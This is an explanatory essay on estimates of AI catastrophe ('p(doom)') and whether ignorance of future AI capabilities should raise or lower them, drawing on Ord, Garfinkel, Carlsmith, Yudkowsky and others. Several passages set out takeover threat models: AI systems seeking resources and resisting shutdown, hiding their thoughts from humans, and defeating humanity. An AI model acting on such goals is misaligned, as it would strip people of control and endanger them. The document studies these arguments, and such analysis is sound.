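# Unknown AI capabilities and estimates of catastrophe: does uncertainty make the risk larger or smaller?

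## What an estimate of AI catastrophe is made of

An estimate of AI catastrophe is someone's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill a great many people or end human control over the future. Researchers and journalists usually call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Some speakers use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, as Scribner explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, and forecasting studies usually set the threshold at 10% of the world population. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Either can happen without the other, since humanity could recover from a billion deaths or could lose control permanently with few deaths.

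People who compare threats to humanity often put AI at the top. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Yet researchers know far less about what future AI systems will be able to do than about the effects of warheads or carbon dioxide, which raises the question of how much of AI's high rating comes from that ignorance.

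### Ord's table

The best-known comparison is in *The Precipice* (2020), where the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of a range of hazards would cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe is slightly broader than extinction and loss of control. It covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including a collapse without recovery. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, an online commentary, discusses most of his figures, and Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) discussed his pandemic estimates with him in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

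| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values ("unaligned" AI) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made hazards that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made hazards, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
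| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The rows run roughly from what scientists know least, at the top, to what they know best, at the bottom. Astronomers have data on asteroids and fairly well-tested models of impacts, but nobody has observed a machine outthinking humanity. Ord rated unforeseen hazards, which by definition nobody has thought of yet, about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. One possible reason for this pattern is that study tends to rule out worst cases, which nobody can yet do for AI. Not everyone agrees with the ranking. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, regards every such figure as a wild guess but considers doom from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Scribner.

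Ord warned that his figures show orders of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI means anything from about 1 in 30 to 3 in 10. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* treats even this margin as surprisingly narrow for such a topic. It also points out that the estimate could be too high by a much larger factor than it could be too low, since a risk of 1 in 10 could turn out to be a hundred times lower but not a hundred times higher.

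Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control of the future. He also mentions deliberate misuse of powerful AI and a slow slide in which people hand over more and more decisions, but he doesn't make clear whether the 1 in 10 in the AI row includes them. If it leaves them out, his total for AI should be higher than the table shows.

### Four people, several different events

Ord's estimate predates the systems that made AI widely discussed. Newer figures come mostly from public talks, interviews and social media, and the people who give them often have different events in mind.

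Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He named no event or deadline, and he gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well", which leaves no room for a middling future. The figure is therefore hard to treat as a forecast that anyone could later check.

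Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), was more exact in September 2026, putting the chance that all humans die in the next decade above 10%. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* adds that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later ones that improve themselves. "Above 10%" is still only a lower bound, consistent with an estimate of 11% or 60%.

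Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave a higher estimate in October. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He sets no date for the deaths. The two to ten years he mentions is the period in which he says human actions will settle the outcome.

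Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, has given similar estimates for different outcomes. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI takes control from humans. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. These cannot all be the same quantity unless losing control nearly always leads to extinction. Hinton calls the figures gut feelings. In 2024 he said that his own view was above 50% and that he quoted 10% to 20% out of regard for colleagues who worry less.

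So ranking these four men by their percentages would mean little. Such numbers also partly reflect how little the speaker knows. Irving claims no precision for his 50% and presents it as a sign that basic debates about AI remain open. Axios notes that among people at an AI laboratory, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

### The vocabulary of such estimates

All of the figures above are credences, which are people's degrees of belief in a claim, stated as probabilities. A credence doesn't require a record of past cases, so people can hold one about an event that has never happened, and two well-informed people can hold different ones without either having miscalculated.

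The same credence can be based on very different amounts of knowledge. Suppose someone has tossed a coin ten thousand times and found it fair. Their credence that the next toss will come up heads is 50%, and one more head should barely change it. Now suppose the coin is bent and nobody has tossed it. Someone who regards every possible bias as equally likely would also say 50%, but should move to two-thirds after a single head. The credence held before weighing a piece of evidence is called the prior. When evidence is scarce, as with the bent coin, the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

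One way to choose a prior is to use a reference class, a set of past cases that shows how often something happens. Ord bases his low figures for natural hazards on such a class. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that humans have survived some 2,000 centuries of asteroids and volcanoes. If the risk of natural extinction had been 1 in 100 per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 1 in 500 million. At 1 in 1,000 per century, it would have been about 14%. The record therefore nearly rules out the first rate but is only weak evidence against the second.

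There are no past cases of AI that surpasses humans, so the choice of what to compare it to determines the estimate. Someone who treats such AI as a new technology starts with a low estimate, because no technology has yet wiped out humanity, while someone who treats it as the arrival of a more capable species starts with a high one.

Forecasters also cannot easily correct one another afterwards. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, which is to tie each one to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that waiting is not a wholly satisfactory way to test forecasts of human extinction.

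A conditional probability is the chance of one thing on the assumption that another happens. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. This leaves open how likely anyone is to build superintelligence without better alignment. Christiano wrote separately of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Readers who mistake a conditional figure for an overall one can come away far too alarmed, or too calm if they make the opposite mistake.

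Expected harm is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That is one-thousandth of a world population of a little over eight billion, and it is the same whether the risk started at 2% or 50%.

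### Where capability enters

Capability means what an AI system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. Few people fear extinction at the hands of a spelling checker, so any overall estimate has to contain, openly or not, a view of how capable AI will become. The standard way to write this down is to divide the future into capability levels that do not overlap and that between them cover every possibility. For each level one multiplies the chance that AI reaches it, and goes no further, by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Then one adds up the products:

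P(catastrophe) = sum over all levels of P(level) × P(catastrophe given that level)

Here is an invented example for the next ten years. None of the numbers comes from a forecast.

| Highest level that AI reaches | Chance of this level | Chance of catastrophe given it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than today's systems, but short of the best human experts in many fields | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
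| Equal to the best human experts in every field | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Far beyond any human, and able to improve itself | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| All levels | 100% | | 6.65% |

About nine-tenths of the total comes from the highest level, which this imaginary forecaster thinks is unlikely and which anyone would know the least about. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the lowest level to the highest raises the total to 9.64%. Ruling out the highest level and dividing its 20% between the other two, in proportion to their existing probabilities, lowers the total to about 0.8%.

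A second forecaster could also reach 6.65%, with a 95% chance of the highest level, a 7% chance of catastrophe given that level, and no chance of catastrophe from anything less. If self-improving AI of this kind arrived tomorrow, the first forecaster's estimate would rise from 6.65% to 30%, while the second's would rise only to 7%. The two disagree about nearly every part of the estimate except the total, but a list of p(doom) figures would show only the total.

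Real estimates have the same structure, though the people who give them seldom spell it out. In *The Precipice*, Ord starts from a roughly one in two chance that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive within the century. If practically all the danger comes from AI of that kind, his 1 in 10 estimate implies about a one in five chance that its arrival ends in existential catastrophe. Hubinger rates the risk from present models as low but puts the risk for the decade above 10%, so nearly all of that risk comes from systems that do not exist yet.

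Irving is more specific about which abilities would be enough. *Media Monitor* (2026) lists the four named in the essay: hacking, persuasion, hiding thoughts from humans, and planning and coordination among many AI agents. Irving considers these close to what companies already deliberately train for. If that is right, AI is closer to the dangerous level than talk of godlike machines suggests, and estimates should assign more probability to AI reaching it.

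An estimate of AI catastrophe can be uncertain in two ways. We may not know what level of capability AI will reach, and we may not know what would happen if it reached that level. Reducing the first uncertainty does not necessarily reduce the second, because the chance of catastrophe at a given level also depends on the systems' goals, who controls them and how well people respond. Some forecasting studies now collect probabilities under stated assumptions about AI progress, which at least separates the two uncertainties.

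### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about the unknown abilities of AI tend to mix up how likely a catastrophe is, how large the expected harm is and what to do about it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

The narrowest question is whether ignorance of AI capabilities should change the probability of catastrophe. In the sum, ignorance could raise that probability by making dangerous capability levels more probable, or by raising the chance of disaster at one of those levels. It could also lower the probability by doing the reverse.

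Ignorance can change the expected harm without changing the probability of catastrophe, because expected harm also depends on how many people would die. If a disaster has a 1% probability and would kill one billion people, the expected toll is 10 million deaths. If experts then conclude that it is equally likely to kill one billion or all eight billion, the probability of catastrophe is still 1%, but the expected toll rises to 45 million. If they instead concluded that it might kill fewer than one billion, the expected toll would fall.

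Deciding what to do also depends on the downsides of a precaution, whether anyone can undo a mistake, and who bears the danger. Ord's recent case for a moratorium on superintelligence rests partly on such grounds. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises an interview in which he argues that anyone who imposes enormous risks on strangers should meet ordinary standards of evidence, and that even a 1% chance matters. Someone could accept this and still think Ord's own estimate of 1 in 10 is too high. Irving also argues for a pause now, because the disputes behind the 50% estimate will not be resolved in time, so this case for acting does not depend on getting a better estimate first.

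Harford doubts that exchanging such numbers helps much with decisions. He retells a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but the planners never asked whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles.

Some people argue that unknown AI capabilities make catastrophe more likely, because a system with abilities that nobody anticipated can defeat safeguards that nobody knew to strengthen. Others argue that the less we know about future AI systems, the less confident we should be in predictions of catastrophe, because those predictions require many specific things to be true of systems that do not yet exist. A third group refuses to estimate the probability at all, because they think no evidence now available can justify a number, high or low.

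## Why hazards that are hard to study keep looking worse

Poorly understood hazards may rank high in Ord's table simply because studying a hazard usually makes people less worried about it, while their initial worry about hazards nobody can study remains. Ben Garfinkel (2022) argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that this can happen even when everyone reasons well. A speculative risk is one that people have to judge mainly by abstract argument because they lack data and tested models.

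Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, considers someone who has just heard of a hazard and thinks it might threaten human survival. For a few hazards, he thinks this person could reasonably put the chance of existential catastrophe by default at roughly 10%. If they could then understand the hazard much better, there is about a 90% chance that they would become less worried. Researchers can provide that understanding for only some hazards, so people stay worried about the ones that are hard to study while their worry about the others falls.

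He is contrasting climate change with AI. Climate researchers have reasonably trustworthy models. They know something about what large temperature changes did in the past, and they can see how well humans and other species cope with different climates today. Their basic concepts, such as temperature and sea level, are precise.

People assessing the danger from misaligned AI have much less evidence. Their arguments rely on rough analogies and on ambiguous concepts such as "objectives" and "intelligence". They can study existing systems, but future ones will probably be very different. Their only precedent is the evolution of human intelligence, which differs from AI development in important ways. They also have to guess what future developers will want and believe. Garfinkel finds it hard to see how anyone could become really confident that misaligned AI posed very little danger, even if that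 were true. He notes that Ord himself calls AI "the most speculative case for a major risk" in *The Precipice*.

The AI systems that Garfinkel mentioned in 2022 played video games, and researchers can now experiment on far more capable models. This resolves only part of his complaint, because nobody can yet test the future systems that worry people such as Hubinger.

Garfinkel concludes that the special concern about AI among people who study existential risks "might largely reflect" how hard the risk is to analyse. He wrote "mostly" instead of "largely" in an earlier, shorter version. He measured nothing in either version, so his argument shows how ignorance could produce AI's high ranking, but not how much of the ranking is due to ignorance.

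### An example with six hazards

Suppose that six hazards each have an independent 10% chance of being real, meaning that they would cause a catastrophe if people did nothing special to prevent it. Scientists can study five of them well enough to find out whether they are real, but cannot study the sixth at all.

The chance that all five studied hazards turn out to be harmless is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. In that case, the credence for each of the five falls to zero, and the sixth hazard ranks first at its original 10%, although nobody has learned anything about it. In the other 41% of cases, scientists find that at least one of the five is real, and the sixth ranks below it.

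The sixth hazard will usually be harmless too. The chance that it ranks first and is harmless is 59% times 90%, or about 53%, so more often than not people will worry most about something harmless. Garfinkel accepts this and describes a person who concentrates on AI while expecting to "look over-worried after the fact" to better-informed observers. This person has not made a mistake, because they cannot tell beforehand whether the sixth hazard is real.

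### The slot machines

One commenter on the post compared the choice between hazards to a bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly picks among levers whose payouts are unknown. The gambler should often try the levers they know least about, because one might turn out to be good. The commenter thought people should likewise spend more time on poorly understood hazards, but not fear them more than their expected payoff warrants.

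Garfinkel replied that the comparison treats learning about a risk and working to reduce it as the same action, when in practice they are often separate. He proposed a different game with two slot machines. Each machine either always pays or never pays, and the gambler starts out 90% confident that any given machine never pays. Pulling a lever doesn't reveal whether the machine has paid. The first machine has a model number, so the gambler can call the manufacturer to find out. The second has no markings.

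Most likely, the gambler soon learns that the first machine is almost certainly a dud, but still thinks there is about a 10% chance that the second one pays. A rational gambler should now be more optimistic about the second machine than the first and keep pulling its lever. By analogy, Garfinkel thinks people should tend to fear speculative risks more than risks they have been able to check.

Another objection in the thread was that this depends on there being few machines. With a great many, the gambler would eventually find one that certainly paid and could ignore the unmarked one. In the six-hazard example, the chance that all the studied hazards prove harmless falls to about 35% if there are ten of them instead of five, and to about half of 1% if there are fifty. Garfinkel's answer is that only a handful of hazards look at first as though they might end humanity by default. His tentative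 list has nuclear war, misaligned AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change, and overpopulation or resource exhaustion. With a list that short, it is not surprising if an ambiguous hazard ranks highest.

The same objector suggested that societies already stop activities they know are dangerous, so only the doubtful ones are left to argue about. That would make the pattern more common, since hazards confirmed by study would also drop out of the debate. But nuclear weapons are plainly dangerous and several countries still have them, so this can be at most part of the explanation.

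### Why not lower the estimate now?

It seems odd to say that AI has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe and that further study would probably lower that estimate. If someone thinks the estimate will probably fall, why don't they lower it now?

The answer is a rule of probability that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, named after the conservation laws of physics. It is also known as the law of total expectation. Let H be a hypothesis, such as "this hazard is real", and let E be a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then:

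P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The left side is today's credence. The right side is the average of the two credences a person might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its probability. The rule requires the two sides to be equal, but it doesn't require a rise and a fall to be equally likely. A likely small change in one direction can balance an unlikely large change in the other.

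Suppose we estimate that a suspected hazard has a 10% chance of being real. If study can settle the question, there is a 90% chance that the estimate falls to zero and a 10% chance that it rises to 100%, so the average estimate after study is still 10%. The same holds when the evidence is imperfect. Suppose that 95% of suspected hazards that are harmless pass a certain test, as do 10% of those that are real. Our hazard then has an 86.5% chance of passing, which should lower the estimate to about 1.2%, and a 13.5% chance of failing, which should raise it to about 67%. The average is again 10%, although the estimate is more than six times as likely to fall as to rise.

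Someone who lowered the 10% to 5% in advance would lose money on bets about hazards of this kind. They would think $5 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the hazard is real. If they sold ten such tickets, each on a different hazard, they would collect $50 and should expect to pay out $100.

Gregory Lewis (2022) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that one should usually see forecasts drift steadily in one direction. Many forecasters feel that such drift is a sign of poor reasoning. They often compare forecasts to share prices: if everyone knew that a price was likely to rise, buyers would already have bid it up. Lewis's example is the French presidential election of 2022. In January of that year, the forecasting site Metaculus put Emmanuel Macron's chance of re-election at about 60%. Someone who agreed should have expected the next piece of news to favour Macron,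 since good news is more common on the way to a win. In the example, good news raises the estimate to 63%, while bad news is more surprising and lowers it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average is still 60%.

Estimates below 50% normally drift downward, so a person at 10% should expect to become gradually less worried. A person at 50%, which is roughly Irving's estimate for AI, should usually have no idea which way their estimate will move. The expectation Garfinkel describes, that clarity will bring relief, is therefore natural for people with low estimates but would be strange in someone already at 80%.

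Lewis also shows why it is a bad idea to adjust a forecast ahead of the drift. If well-calibrated forecasters give each of ten events a 90% chance, a rival gives each 99%, and nine of them happen, the rival was closer to the truth nine times out of ten. That looks impressive if we count only how often each forecast was closer. But the rival has a worse Brier score, which measures squared error so that lower is better. The rival gets 0.196 and the others get 0.180, because the one miss outweighs the nine small gains. By symmetry, the scores would be the same for ten hazards of which one is real, if the well-calibrated forecasters gave each hazard 10% and the rival gave each 1%.

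Estimates can also drift because time passes. Lewis points out that when a question asks whether something will happen by a fixed date, the forecast should fall slightly each day it doesn't happen. An estimate of AI catastrophe by 2100 may therefore decline for decades even if no one learns much about what AI can do.

The rule does forbid counting every possible result in favour of the same conclusion. Yudkowsky takes an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. Courts took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches were thought to put on a show of virtue. An AI forecaster would make the same mistake by becoming more worried when a test revealed a dangerous ability but no less worried when it found nothing. If a positive result would have counted as evidence of danger,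 a negative result must reduce the forecaster's worry, though perhaps only very slightly if the test is unreliable.

### Worry that people can see coming

So far the most likely change has been downward. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), warns of a foreseeable change upward. A company releases a better model, people try it, and many who were not worried about AI become much more worried. This makes sense if the model surprised them, but much less sense if they had expected AI to improve at about that rate, because they should already have taken the improvement into account.

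Carlsmith derives a limit on how much a person can consistently expect their worry to grow. Nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their credence will one day be *x* times as high, because credences cannot fall below zero. If someone at 1% thought there was a 60% chance of later reaching 2%, their possible future credences would average at least 1.2%, which is more than their credence today. A person at 1% should therefore see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%.

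The limit is severe for very low estimates. David Thorstad, a philosopher who is sceptical of existential risk from AI, once gave a figure of 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone with that estimate should see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever finding evidence that raises it to 0.2%. Carlsmith applies the same test to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% should think it less than 1% likely that they will ever drop to 99%.

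He suspects that people break the rule because distant events don't feel real to them. In one of his examples, a person is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall estimate should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But while the model is still far off, they may guess that they would be at only 20% after seeing a scary smart GPT-6, which gives an overall estimate of 18%. The gap between the two estimates comes entirely from failing to imagine their own later reaction.

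Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. In a 2021 report he put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced system by then at 65%. This implied a risk of about 8% if they did build it. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that when faced with machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

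This reasoning assumes that people will judge the risk better later, when they are more frightened. Someone with a fear of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to raise it today. Carlsmith tends to trust his future self about AI, because that person will have seen much more of it, but he calls this a judgment call. He also doubts that anyone has a complete set of expectations about their own future beliefs. When an old estimate turns out to have been far too low, he would rather people say "oops" and move to a better one than keep the old one to stay consistent.

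Some foreseeable increases in worry involve no mistake. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace, in which a passenger on a boat going down a river is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign after one mile. There is an 80% chance that no sign appears and the risk rises to 10%, and a 20% chance that the sign appears and the risk falls to zero. The passenger can therefore predict that they will probably become more afraid and that they will probably survive.

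AI could follow this course if people find out how capable it is before they find out whether systems that capable are dangerous. The waterfall stands for the arrival of a capability level, and its size stands for what happens at that level. Garfinkel's argument is about evidence of the waterfall's size, which is hard to get and would probably reassure someone who starts out at 10%. The two arguments are compatible, and a person can reasonably expect their worry to grow as AI improves and then to shrink if the improved systems prove manageable. The growth still has to stay within the limit, so a passenger who missed the sign and jumped to 50% would need a new reason to think the waterfall was big.

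### Is 10% the right place to start?

Several commenters on Garfinkel's post agreed with the general idea but disputed the numbers. One said that many things could provoke the reaction "maybe that could be a huge threat", and that about 99% of them would later look implausible. If the credence fell to 1% for each of those and rose to 100% for the rest, the starting credence could be no higher than 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or roughly 2%. The commenter added that 10% would be easier to justify if many people had thought hard about the hazard and were still worried.

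Another reader answered that small changes to these assumptions bring the figure back up. If one hazard in ten is certain to kill and the estimates for the other nine fall to 1%, the starting credence is about 11%. Garfinkel called the 10% "a bit arbitrary" and said he meant it only for the most plausible candidates. For most proposed catastrophes, such as one caused by honeybee collapse, he would start below 1%. He would have given overpopulation something like 10% in the 1960s and 1970s, when many serious people feared it, though it turned out not to be a major risk.

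The dispute affects the size of the estimate more than the ranking. If all six hazards in the earlier example start at 2%, the chance that study clears the first five rises to about 90%, so the unstudied hazard comes first even more often, but with an estimate of only 2%. If study can only bring the others down to 1%, as the commenter assumed, its estimate is just twice theirs. Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as climate change. Lack of study alone could produce a gap that wide only if the starting credence for AI were high and the evidence about climate were very reassuring.

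Garfinkel thinks differences in starting credence explain much of the disagreement about AI. Some people who are very worried ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone. He thinks this question assumes a starting credence near 50%, which evidence would have to lower. He and others start with a low credence and want arguments for raising it. It isn't clear how to choose between these starting points, or even exactly what a starting credence means in this case.

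Another commenter objected that AI should start with a higher risk estimate than the other hazards, because a technology's expected power is itself evidence of danger. The commenter mostly agreed with Garfinkel that the evidence on whether powerful AI would cause extinction is poor. But there is better evidence that AI more powerful than humans may well arrive this century, and the commenter thought this was enough to make the risk "pretty high" without much else. They suggested that 50% might not be an unreasonable starting estimate if such AI does arrive. Combined with Ord's roughly even chance that it arrives this century, this would give an overall risk of about 25%.

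The objection has some force, because the six-hazard example gives every hazard the same prior and so assumes that how hard a hazard is to study is unrelated to how dangerous it is. The two may be related for AI, since nobody has experience of machines more capable than people. However, the 50% figure is no better supported than the 10% figure. Evidence about AI's power shows that it could have enormous effects, but a separate argument is needed to show that these are as likely as not to be fatal.

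Garfinkel limits his explanation to people who find the case for extinction from AI suggestive but "far from clearcut". Ord, who calls the case speculative, fits that description well. Other people believe that the existing arguments, together with the evidence from evolution, count strongly or even almost decisively in favour of AI progress leading to extinction by default. They don't regard AI as hard to assess, so lack of study cannot explain their high estimates. To change their minds, someone would have to show that those arguments fail.

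## The case that unknown capabilities make catastrophe more likely

Many people with high estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe argue that not knowing what future AI will be able to do makes disaster more likely. They have several arguments for this, and each relies on a further claim, about AI or the people building it, that does not follow from ignorance alone.

### Predicting the result without the moves

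A weak chess player can be almost certain of losing to a world champion without being able to predict the champion's moves. Anyone who could reliably predict them would play as well as the champion.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay from October 2008, Yudkowsky imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would make the same guess about what either would do. His belief that Kasparov is better changes only how he expects the game to end.

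He later called this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about an intelligence greater than any human's. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him that no one could write it. Under Vingean uncertainty, people become less sure of what an agent will do but more sure of where its actions will lead.

The essay *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move, such as 5% each if there are 20 and you have no idea which is best. RandomBlue chooses its moves at random according to your probabilities. In any given position, your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

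A surprising move also means opposite things in the two games. If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought was bad, you have probably overlooked something and are in more trouble than you realised, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You can hold both beliefs only because you lack the computing power to follow every line of play to its end.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), apply the idea to human extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes it at length. The book begins by separating "hard calls" from "easy calls". Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but anyone can predict that the cube will melt. Similarly, you can be almost certain that your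 lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will come up.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easy to predict that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but hard to predict how. Their best guess is that it would use technology that people had not thought possible, much as the Aztecs had no idea of guns. They also count human extinction among the easy predictions. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on their website, says that the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, isn't meant to express complete certainty. The book also gives an example of an easy prediction that failed. Anyone would have expected Vesna Vulović to die when her plane crashed in 1972, but she survived.

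### A contest and a decisive edge

The ice cube is an easy call because physicists know a great deal about heat, and the lottery is an easy call because everybody knows the odds. In both cases, forecasters know a lot about the system as a whole even though they don't know the details. Both examples also depend on counting outcomes as equally likely, which is harder to justify for AI.

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that even a full set of probabilities for Kasparov's chess moves would not tell you who wins, because you also need to know that he is trying to win. By contrast, predicting where a pinball ends up takes only a model of each bounce.

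Chess also guarantees that one player's win is the other's loss, but people and companies can succeed in many ways that leave everyone else alive. The weaker chess player also can't bring in extra pieces, ask allies for help or shut the opponent down. Applying the chess prediction to AI requires showing that AI systems would have goals incompatible with human survival, and that their advantage would be large enough to overcome everything people could do in response.

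The usual argument for expecting a contest is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It would have a reason to acquire money, which it could use to hire research assistants or pay for computers. A system with very different goals would have the same reason, and also a reason to avoid being shut down. If this is right, we could predict conflict without knowing the system's final goal.

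Sceptics reply that real systems' goals will depend on what developers intend and how they train the systems, rather than being drawn at random from all possible goals, and that power may be of little use for goals formed this way. Some philosophers also argue that a general intelligence would reflect on its aims and give up monstrous ones. Bales and colleagues answer that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without giving up their aims. That is a fair answer to the claim that intelligence guarantees decency, but it doesn't show that AI systems will have dangerous goals.

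There are several reasons to expect AI systems to gain a decisive advantage over people. Bales and colleagues describe systems that greatly exceed people at the tasks that bring power, whether or not those systems have a single quality called intelligence. They add that software is easy to copy, so a huge population of human-level systems could become powerful by cooperating, and that people might simply hand over power because the systems are useful. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that an attack by AI systems could succeed against the whole world. It concludes that anyone about to build such AI should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous, rather than why it would be.

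*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position, uses the board game Go to argue that AI will not stop at the human level. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. However, Go has exact rules, and a program can easily practise it millions of times. Wars and political campaigns have no such rules and can't be practised this way. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* treats gaining power over the physical world as a separate step in the argument of the book it reviews, after AI becomes superhumanly intelligent.

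The MIRI statement argues from the premises that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level, that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that building such systems with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. Vingean uncertainty explains only why someone who accepts these premises need not be able to describe the attack. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would certainly decide to, or that it would refuse to serve its makers.

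### When failure is the default

The second argument is about engineering. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, an online essay, uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI smarter than humans. It contrasts two kinds of project. In "default-success" projects, such as airliners, accidents are the exception. Airliners rarely crash, and when one does, several independent things have usually gone wrong at once, such as bad weather and a pilot's failure to follow a checklist. In the other kind, failure is the default. A newly written program will usually crash the first time it runs, and after the programmer fixes one bug, a second is enough to crash it again.

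According to the essay, failure is the default when people try something for the first time, as in rocket test launches, and when a competent adversary is trying to break the system, as in computer security. Building an AI smarter than its makers could involve both.

In such projects, surprises mostly lower the chance of success. Suppose a rocket has ten parts that must all work, and each independently has an 80% chance of working on the first launch. The chance of success is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If the engineers then discover an overlooked eleventh part that is also essential and equally reliable, the chance drops to about 9%. An overlooked part in an airliner with millions of safe flights should worry engineers much less, because it has been working all along.

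The essay describes an imagined dispute between Alice, who gives a high probability of doom, and Bob, who says she is overconfident because people are bad at predicting new technology. In one real exchange of this kind the estimates were about 10% and 0.5%, and in another they were 90% and 10%. According to the essay, Alice and Bob may be equally uncertain about the future but disagree about whether things go well or badly when people don't know what they are doing. Similarly, if a company's head of security thinks its computers are almost certainly insecure, the fact that nobody there fully understands the system is not reassuring.

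The essay also argues that Bob's argument gives no reason to stop at any particular estimate. If uncertainty rules out 90%, it is unclear why it should permit 30%, since both are far above the near-zero chance that an ordinary new technology will cause extinction. The essay accepts that doubt about one's own reasoning should lower very high estimates, and its worked example goes from 99% to 90% for that reason. But it argues that most doubts should be about particular things. For example, its author thinks that an international ban on large AI projects is unlikely, and being unsure about this makes the author more hopeful.

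The essay argues that confident predictions of disaster can be right. Its example is the people who said in February 2020 that Covid had about a 90% chance of being a disaster. Most of them got details wrong, as everyone did, but those errors hardly mattered. Because the essay chose this example after the outcome was known, it shows that such predictions can succeed but is little evidence of how often they do.

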